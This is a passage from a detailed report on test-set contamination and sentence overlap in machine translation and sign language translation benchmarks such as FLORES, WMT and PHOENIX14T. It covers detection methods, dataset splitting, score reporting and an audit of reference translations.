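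Chen and colleagues also counted how often words found only in the old reference appeared in the new translation. The rate was about 1% for both models, close to the average for all 32, so there is no direct evidence that they reproduce FLORES from memory. They may instead have adapted to its style and sentence structure, which the rewriting kept. A Chinese speaker who checked a selection of outputs found 61 errors in Seed-X's and 54 in Qwen3.5-9B's, yet Seed-X scored between 4 and 10 BLEU points higher.

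Rewriting can also change how hard a sentence is to translate. Average scores across all the models fell by 4.3 points for Chinese sentences set in Singapore and rose by 2.5 for Malagasy sentences set in Madagascar. A change in difficulty could therefore explain a two-point difference, but not a fall of nine points across most languages.

Llama's scores suggest that it was a fair control for Bloomz, even if it had trained on FLORES. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) marks FLORES as contaminated in all seven models it lists, including Llama 3.1 8B. But Llama did slightly better on the rewritten sentences than on the originals, so any training on FLORES had no visible effect on its scores.

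### What carries over to sign language

In sign language datasets, a translation that appears in both the training and test sets is paired with a different video in each. None of the planted conditions quite matches this. Planting both the source and its translation is like including the test video in the training set, and planting only the translation is like training on text without video.

Bloomz is a closer comparison, because it recalled a memorised translation from a source it may never have trained on. The two studies seem to disagree about the translation side. Translations had almost no effect when Kocyigit and colleagues planted them alone, but they accounted for nearly all of the recall in Bloomz. This is probably because Bloomz learned each translation as the answer to some source sentence, so another sentence with the same content could trigger its recall. Repeated sentences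 in sign language data are also paired with a source, since each training copy has its own video.

A language model also needs to understand some of the source to benefit from overlap. The planted Wolof sentences didn't help a model that couldn't read Wolof. Similarly, GASLT gained nothing from the repeated sentences in CSL-Daily, while SignCL, which recognised more of the signing, gained a great deal.

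The size of the effect doesn't transfer to PHOENIX14T. Kocyigit and colleagues planted every test item in the training data, while most of the overlap in PHOENIX14T consists of near-duplicates, which neither study planted. But a sign language model goes through its small training set many times, so it has far more opportunity to memorise sentences.

### Checks that need no training data

The simplest way to check whether a closed model trained on a test item is to give it the first part and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) is about two ways this check can fail. A model may complete a common sentence without having trained on the test set's copy of it, or fail to reproduce a rare sentence that it did train on.

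Other checks use the probabilities a model assigns to each token, where the developer makes them available. A model should assign high probabilities to memorised text, but also to easy-to-predict text it hasn't memorised. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that for modern models these probabilities are often very similar for text the model has and hasn't trained on.

A more rigorous check uses the order of the test items. A model that has never trained on the published file should assign the items no higher probability in their published order than in a random one. If the published order is compared with 99 random orders, it would be the most probable by chance only 1% of the time. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes this approach as having provable control over false positives. However, the check can't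 detect a test set that the developer shuffled before training, and it doesn't measure how much training on the test set raised the score.

*Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) applied the ordering test to seven multilingual benchmarks and seven models, some of them closed. Almost every combination showed signs of contamination. Chance would produce two or three positives among 49 tests at the usual 5% error rate, so it can't explain the result.

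Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, developed a check for memorised text that needs only the model's output. The model predicts the next token in a document, first from the document alone and then with extracts from three similar documents in the same dataset placed before it. The extracts usually improve predictions on unfamiliar text, because they provide clues to what comes next, but tend to worsen them on memorised text. In one patent document from a model's training data, adding the extracts corrected 2 wrong predictions and made 11 correct ones wrong. In a newer patent, it corrected 10 and made 1 wrong.

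Only about a tenth of the positions in a document change, so the method focuses on words that the document shares with the extracts. It checks 16 positions in each of 100 documents, which takes 3,200 requests. Lau and colleagues tested it on 11 open models with known training data.

| Check | Needs probabilities? | AUC | Seen datasets detected, at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word completion | no | 0.73 | not given |
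| Min-K% (the least probable tokens) | yes | 0.60 | 13% |
| zlib (probability adjusted for how well the text compresses) | yes | 0.76 | 15% |
| CoDeC (effect of context on probability) | yes | 0.96 | 70% |
| Lau and colleagues' method | no | 0.95 | 89% |

AUC is the chance that a check gives a higher score to a dataset the model trained on than to one it didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

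At the best of these error rates, the method detects 89% of the datasets a model has trained on and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the model had trained on one in ten of the datasets checked, about a third of the datasets it flagged would be false positives. The method also judges whole datasets and can't identify which sentences leaked. The unseen datasets all dated from after the models' training cut-off, so the method may partly have detected differences in age or style. Lau and colleagues call their results on closed commercial models mainly exploratory.

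Later training can hide evidence that a model was trained on benchmark questions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested models that had trained on such questions and then gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Three common types of check had average AUCs between 0.47 and 0.57, where random guessing gives 0.5. A method that compares the model with a reference model still reached about 0.88, but outsiders rarely have a suitable reference for a closed model.

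*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that these checks detect past exposure but can't certify that a model's next version won't have trained on the test sentences. A model that searches the web during a test can also find the answers there without having trained on them.

### FLORES and the WMT test sets in 2026

The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists new versions of FLORES in Chakma, Savoyard and three languages of Mozambique. Many languages have hardly any other test, so a leak of FLORES into training data can compromise most of the evidence available for them.

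Adding a new language, such as Chakma, to an existing test set leaves the original sentences unchanged. When a model translates from Chakma into English, the reference is an English sentence that has been online for years, and the model may have memorised it. Translation into Chakma is a better test, because models trained before the Chakma version was released can't have memorised its Chakma sentences.

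Exposure also varies by language. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) searched training data in 208 languages for the first ten tokens of each FLORES sentence. The data's creators had tried to exclude FLORES, and the search found no matches for 72% of the languages. But it found 7,155 matches in Samoan, an average of more than three per sentence in the test set.

WMT makes a new test set every year. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers chose recent text to limit overlap with training data. The news articles were from February 2025, the social media posts were mostly from March and April, and translators produced new reference translations for the test. The Japanese stories were older, dating from 1938 and 1942, and models may well have trained on them. However, their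 new Chinese translations were not public, and in the experiments that planted test sentences in training data, seeing a source sentence without its translation barely raised scores.

Automatic scoring has problems even when the test sentences are new. In 2025, the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human judges placed it considerably lower. WMT (2026) therefore promises, in its rules for the following year, human evaluation of nearly all systems and no preliminary rankings from automatic scores.

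WMT's 2026 organisers released unseen documents on 18 June, and translations were due by 2 July. Participants may train on any data but must describe what they used. Many language pairs have no human reference. According to WMT's description of a related task, the existing references are machine translations that people have corrected or that software has selected and checked. BLEU is likely to favour systems whose wording resembles the machine translation behind such a reference, even if no system has trained on the test set.

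A WMT test set is most trustworthy in the weeks after its release. The organisers then publish it and recommend past test sets for developing new systems. A model released in 2026 may have been trained on the WMT 2023 test set, or its developers may have used that set to choose settings, so a high score on it is much weaker evidence of translation quality than the same score was in 2023.

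## Reporting scores and choosing test sets when text repeats

Much professional translation is repetitive. Contracts, drug leaflets and software manuals reuse whole paragraphs, and clients usually want the approved wording again. If researchers remove every test sentence that overlaps with the training data, the score will understate how useful a system is for this work. Filtering PHOENIX14T this way has the same problem, since weather presenters say much the same things every evening.

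### How close matches help in real translation work

Koehn and Senellart (2010) combined a translation memory with a statistical translation system. Their method kept the parts of a stored translation that still applied and had the system translate the rest. For fuzzy matches above 70%, it did better than either the memory or the system alone.

A stored translation quickly becomes less useful as the match gets weaker. The table gives the BLEU score for reusing a ten-word translation unedited when one unbroken stretch of words differs from the reference.

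| Words that match | Difference at the end | Difference in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.0 | 65.8 |
| 80% | 76.0 | 52.5 |
| 70% | 63.9 | 38.0 |
| 50% | 39.3 | 0 |

Bulté and Tezcan (2019) brought the idea to neural translation with a method called neural fuzzy repair. It looks up a similar source sentence in the memory and attaches that sentence's translation to the new input. During training, the model learns which parts of the attached text to copy.

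Nieminen and colleagues tested this method by translating more than 70,000 English sentences into Finnish. They don't give scores by match band, but they varied how many matches the model could find. A standard model without retrieval scored 31.1 BLEU. A fuzzy repair model scored 32.3 when it searched its own five million training pairs and 41.1 when it searched a larger database. The model and the test sentences were the same in both searches, so the 8.8-point difference came from the better supply of matches.

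The benefit also depends on the kind of text. These are the five kinds with the most matches, out of up to 1,000 test sentences each.

| Text | Sentences with a match | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Film and television subtitles | 822 | 28.2 |
| Medicines | 654 | 58.9 |
| EU legal texts | 589 | 69.8 |
| Bible | 523 | 93.4 |
| Mozilla software | 482 | 69.2 |

Subtitles have the most matches but by far the lowest score. Nieminen and colleagues point out that subtitles are short and often non-literal, so an earlier translation of a similar line may not help. The Bible score is so high that the system must mostly be reproducing an existing Finnish Bible. That is fine for someone who wants the standard text, but the score is very weak evidence of how the system would translate a new sermon.

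Copying can also lower scores. A version trained only on examples with similar *translations* did not learn to ignore bad matches, and its subtitle score fell to 17.4.

Nieminen and colleagues deliberately used only scores that reward shared wording, so their results don't show whether the translations also got closer to the references in meaning. Rao and colleagues have some evidence from sign language. On CSL-Daily's development set, retrieval reduced the average distance in meaning between outputs and references from 0.234 to 0.206, as measured by a separate embedding model.

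### Matching the test set to its use

Suppose $s_k$ is a system's average score on sentences in similarity bin $k$, $p_k$ is the share of test sentences in that bin, and $u_k$ is the share of sentences in the bin once people start using the system. The test score then differs from the average score in use by

$$\sum_k p_k s_k-\sum_k u_k s_k=\sum_k (p_k-u_k)\,s_k$$

This difference is zero for every possible system only if the shares are equal, $p_k = u_k$. The right amount of overlap in a test set is therefore the amount expected in use. As before, the formula applies only to scores that are averages over sentences, and corpus BLEU is not such an average.

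A test set with the wrong mix of repeated and new sentences can also cause systems to be ranked incorrectly. In this invented example, system A is good at reusing earlier translations and system B is better at translating new sentences.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on unfamiliar sentences | 30 | 38 |
| Score on close matches | 80 | 60 |
| Average if 10% are close matches | 35.0 | 40.2 |
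| Average if 60% are close matches | 60.0 | 51.2 |

A is the better choice once close matches make up more than about 29% of the work. Buyers can estimate their own share by calculating the training-likeness of a sample of recent text, which requires neither a model nor any videos. If the published results include scores by bin, buyers can then reweight those scores without running a new test.

A weather service should keep repeated sentences in its test set. The fairest test is to train on earlier forecasts and test on later ones, because the test set then repeats about as much of the training text as new forecasts would. The average score can still hide the most important failures. Storm warnings are rare and unlike the usual forecast, so the service should also check the score on the sentences least similar to the training data.

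A legal translator needs a test on new documents, using the translation memory as it stood before each document arrived. Sentences with an exact match in the memory should be scored separately, because the memory already supplies their translations and a translation system is useful mainly for the others.

A general sign language interpreter also has to translate greetings and other stock phrases, but most of what people say at a doctor's appointment or a parents' evening won't be in any training set. Its test set should therefore cover many subjects and use sentences and signers that aren't in the training data. The closest available figure on PHOENIX14T is the score on the quarter of test sentences least like the training data, which is probably still too high because those sentences are also about the weather.

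### Building a split for a new dataset

A dataset meant to test general translation needs a split that keeps the same sentence from appearing in both the training and test sets. Repeated sentences have to be identified before the clips are divided, because a random division can put recordings of one sentence in both sets.

1. Normalise the text, list the distinct sentences and assign each sentence to training, development or test. Every recording of a sentence goes with it.
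2. Compare the parts and remove near-duplicates above a stated threshold. For German, a fuzz.ratio of 80 is a reasonable choice, because Ranum and colleagues found that BLEU became much more sensitive to similarity above that point. It would remove the near-copy of the wind sentence (91) but keep the rain pair (67).
3. Keep signers apart as well or, for text, whole documents, since sentences from one document share names and phrases.
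4. Count the remaining test sentences and calculate the margin of error before anyone trains a model.
5. Publish the list of clips in each part, along with the similarity function, the threshold and the training-likeness of every test sentence.

In the second step, it is usually better to delete the matching sentence from the training set, because deleting it from the test set makes the test smaller and leaves it with an unnaturally high proportion of unusual sentences. Another option is to group similar sentences and keep each group within one part of the split, but this can fail on formulaic text. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in the same group, so a chain of similar weather sentences could put most of the dataset in one group.

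The third step is expensive when several people sign each sentence. Holding out some signers and some sentences divides the recordings into four groups.

| | Training sentences | Held-out sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Training signers | training data | test of new sentences |
| Held-out signers | test of new signers | test of both |

With 20,000 clips spread evenly across signers and sentences, holding out a tenth of the signers and a tenth of the sentences leaves 16,200 clips for training and only 200 that are new in both respects. Holding out a fifth of each leaves 12,800 and 800. The clips that are new in only one respect can't be used for training, but they can form two more test sets, one with new signers and one with new sentences. By comparing the three test scores, researchers can see how much of a drop comes from unfamiliar signers and how much from unfamiliar text. The re-split results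 for PHOENIX14T could not separate these two effects.

Alkain and colleagues also advise designers of new datasets to avoid recurring patterns such as a standard introduction. They accept that careful design leads to small datasets, so they suggest training on large web collections first and then fine-tuning on the small ones. Ni and colleagues propose documenting datasets with a standard 24-field datasheet and ask for details such as each signer's region and dominant hand. The percentage of test sentences that also appear in the training data would be a sensible addition.

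### What a stricter split costs

The margin of error grows as the test set shrinks, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ sentences. In *A Sacred Bird Called the Phoenix*, Czehmann, Yazdani and colleagues (2026) scored TwoStream-SLT on all 642 PHOENIX14T test clips and on a subset of 462. The margin rose from ±2.1 BLEU points on the full set to ±2.4 on the subset, close to the expected increase. By the same rule, a test set of 200 clips would have a margin of about ±3.8 points, and reducing the margin to ±1 point would take about 2,800 clips.

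Removing PHOENIX14T's 31 exact repeats would hardly affect the margin of error. Removing the quarter of test sentences most similar to the training data would increase it to about 2.4 points, which seems acceptable for a test of unfamiliar text.

Several recordings of the same sentence don't count as independent evidence. CSL-Daily's 1,176 test clips contain 798 distinct sentences, so researchers should calculate the margin of error by resampling sentences rather than clips. Resampling clips will make the margin look too small.

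Scores on a new split aren't directly comparable with earlier scores on the old one. The best remedy is to take at least one older system with public code, retrain it on the new split, and publish its scores on both splits, which gives readers a rough idea of how the two sets of scores relate. A stricter split also leaves less training data, which can lower scores for reasons unrelated to overlap.

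### Reporting results on an existing dataset

Researchers who use an existing dataset can keep its split and report more about it. The minimum is the score on the full test set with its margin of error, the score for each similarity bin, the share of references and of outputs that exactly copy a training sentence, and the score of a baseline that only looks up the nearest training sentence. The table below reports these figures for PHOENIX14T, using published results.

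| PHOENIX14T test set, 642 clips | GFSLT-VLP | TwoStream-SLT |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, full test set | 20.3 (± about 2.3) | 28.2 (± 2.1) |
| BLEU, least training-like quarter | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| BLEU, second quarter | 12.2 | 20.5 |
| BLEU, third quarter | 19.1 | 29.5 |
| BLEU, most training-like quarter | 56.0 | 62.5 |
| Average training-likeness of references | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| References identical to a training sentence | 31 (4.8%) | 31 (4.8%) |
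| Outputs identical to a training sentence | 16% | not published |
| BLEU with noise in place of the video | 1.2 or less | not published |
| BLEU for the nearest training sentence | not published | not published |

Most of the figures come from Alkain and colleagues. TwoStream-SLT's full score and margin come from Czehmann and colleagues. GFSLT-VLP's margin and its score on noise come from Ranum and colleagues, both measured on another copy of the model. Fixed bins would be better than quarters for comparing datasets.

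For sign language, the last row could give the highest score that copying could reach, which can be calculated from the references and training text alone. A content score, such as the share of questions that readers can answer from the translation, would also help distinguish correct information from familiar wording.

Papers should also state which scores come from new runs, because a breakdown by similarity has little value if the overall score reported with it came from a different set-up. Ranum and colleagues reran C2RL from a released copy and got 21.2 BLEU on PHOENIX14T, while its developers had reported 26.8. Among the six models they compared, C2RL ranked second by published scores and fifth in the rerun.

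### What an audit found in PHOENIX14T's references

Even a complete table relies on the reference translations being right. Czehmann and colleagues checked this with the help of a deaf signer who is fluent in German Sign Language but learned it as a second language.

The signer first compared glosses with German text for 307 training sentences. In 31.6% of the pairs, the glosses lacked information in the text. Another 10.7% had lexical errors, some of them serious, such as February for August or seven degrees for minus seven. Only 53.7% had minor differences or none. This part of the audit compared two written records, so some of the errors may be in the glosses rather than the signing.

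The signer then watched all 642 test videos, without seeing the glosses or the text, and translated them into German. The signer was confident about 462 of them (72%). Some of the others had cut-off signs, poor picture quality or unclear place signs.

Against the official references, the 462 confident human translations scored 14.8 BLEU. All four systems in the audit did better on the same clips.

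| Translator | BLEU, official references | BLEU, signer's translations as references | BLEURT, official references |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoStream-SLT | 30.3 | 13.4 | 0.626 |
| SEM-SLT | 27.3 | 8.9 | 0.511 |
| SpaMo | 24.9 | 10.6 | 0.574 |
| Signformer | 17.3 | 6.7 | 0.452 |
| Deaf signer | 14.8 | – | 0.573 |

Signformer's higher score does not mean that it understands German Sign Language better than a fluent signer. The official references are transcripts of what the presenter said, and the interpreter shortened and reworded that speech under time pressure. The systems had trained on 7,096 sentences in the presenters' style, while the signer had only the video. On BLEURT, which depends less on wording, the signer scores level with SpaMo and well above Signformer.

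When the signer's translations replaced the official references, every system lost more than half its BLEU score, while TwoStream-SLT's BLEURT fell only from 0.626 to 0.587. SpaMo also moved ahead of SEM-SLT, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure of their order.

The new references offer an easy way to test the effect of overlap, because the videos are the same but the wording didn't come from the broadcasts. The references are probably much less similar to the training sentences, and anyone can check this because Czehmann and colleagues have published them. The fall in BLEU can't measure the effect of overlap by itself, because BLEU penalises any rewording. It would help to compare how far scores fall on familiar and unfamiliar sentences. If models score well partly by recalling training sentences, their scores should fall further on formulaic sentences than on the rest.

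One person produced all the translations, and a second signer would have worded many of them differently. Czehmann and colleagues acknowledge that using several native signers would have been better. Even so, the errors in the glosses and videos are a good reason not to treat small score differences on PHOENIX14T as progress.

### Training on paraphrased translations

If a model has memorised fixed wording, training it on several versions of each translation might make it rely less on that wording. Fabre, Lascar and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Text-side Augmentation For Sign Language Translation*, used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase every training sentence in PHOENIX14T and in Mediapi-RGB, a French Sign Language dataset of news by deaf journalists. They then trained on both the originals and the paraphrases, so each video had two translations.

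| Model and training data | PHOENIX14T BLEU | PHOENIX14T BLEURT | Mediapi-RGB BLEU | Mediapi-RGB BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model, originals | 20.85 | 49.02 | 4.14 | 10.55 |
| Basic model, with paraphrases | 17.35 | 55.01 | 4.71 | 11.56 |
| Basic model, originals twice | not tested | not tested | 4.18 | 10.72 |
| Model with pretrained text layers, originals | 21.29 | 49.42 | 3.70 | 9.68 |
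| Same model, with paraphrases | 19.19 | 54.71 | 3.91 | 10.17 |

On PHOENIX14T, the translations got closer to the references in meaning but further from them in wording, so a researcher who looked only at BLEU would have rejected the change. On the French data, both scores rose, perhaps because a varied news dataset has less fixed wording to lose. Repeating the original sentences made no significant difference there, so the gain came from the new wording rather than from extra training examples.

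Part of the fall in BLEU may be due to formatting. In one published example, the paraphrase changes *vierzehn bis acht grad* ("fourteen to eight degrees") to *14 bis 8 grad*. PHOENIX14T's references spell numbers out, so a model that learns to write digits would lose points for correct temperatures. This might also help explain why BLEU rose slightly in an earlier experiment with GPT-4 paraphrases on the same dataset. *SONAR-SLT* (2025) takes a related approach, adding translations in other languages as training targets, and reports a modest improvement on PHOENIX14T.

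These results are consistent with models relying on memorised wording, but they don't prove it. Fabre and colleagues report only overall scores, and testing this explanation would require checking whether BLEU fell mainly on the sentences most similar to the training data.

### Are the replacement datasets any better?

Alkain and colleagues recommend that researchers move to How2Sign, CSL-News and FLEURS-ASL. All three cover a wider range of subjects than just the weather, which should reduce overlap. But Alkain and colleagues didn't measure overlap in any of them, and nobody else appears to have published a measurement.

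How2Sign has about 80 hours of instructional material in American Sign Language, recorded in a studio. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation*, got 9.45 BLEU when they trained on How2Sign alone and 15.54 when they added YouTube-ASL, a 984-hour web collection. *Think in Latent Thoughts* (2026) reports 13.39. Both papers also used OpenASL, which has 288 hours of American Sign Language from the web.

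| Dataset | Translated clips | Recent BLEU scores | Published overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How2Sign | 35,000 | 15.54 (Hu and colleagues), 13.39 (*Think in Latent Thoughts*) | none |
| OpenASL | 98,000 | 20.75 (Hu and colleagues), 19.55 (*Think in Latent Thoughts*) | none |
| FLEURS-ASL | mainly a test set | above 3.9 | none |
| CSL-News | 751,000 | no standard test score | none |

Lower scores on How2Sign don't prove that it has less overlap, since its vocabulary of 16,000 words makes it harder anyway. Instructional videos may have their own stock openings and closings. At the earlier example's rate of one in 10,000, a test sentence would have a 96% chance of a close match among the 31,085 training clips, although the real rate is probably lower for such varied text. If a model also trained on YouTube-ASL, the overlap check has to include that collection.

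FLEURS-ASL has a different weakness. Its English sentences come from FLORES, which some language models have memorised, and many newer sign language systems use a pretrained language model to write the translation. Memorisation probably hasn't affected scores yet, because systems recognise too little of the signing to recall the right sentence. The best score was only 3.9 BLEU until *Lost in Translation, Found in Embeddings* (2025) reported a higher one. As systems improve, recall could start to inflate their scores.

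The same paper also tested its model on How2Sign without training on any of it, and describes the result as comparable to those of two systems fine-tuned on How2Sign, which scored about 15. Testing on an unseen dataset is a good safeguard because the model can't have learned stock phrases from that dataset's training split, though similar sentences may still occur in the web data.

CSL-News is the least ready to replace PHOENIX14T. It has 1,985 hours of Chinese television news, and Rao and colleagues use it only to pretrain their model before testing on other datasets. News programmes also have routine greetings and headlines, so anyone who builds a test set from CSL-News should check for repeats.

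Most researchers still use PHOENIX14T. *Think in Latent Thoughts*, *FEA-SLT* (2026) and Rao and colleagues all report scores on it, although Hu and colleagues do not. Czehmann and colleagues count more than 30 experiments a year on the dataset since 2020, with no decline in 2025. Ni and colleagues attribute its popularity to convenience. It is free to download and comes with glosses in a consistent format, whereas CSL-Daily requires a signed agreement, How2Sign's raw files total three terabytes, and YouTube-ASL is only a list of links to videos that their owners can delete.
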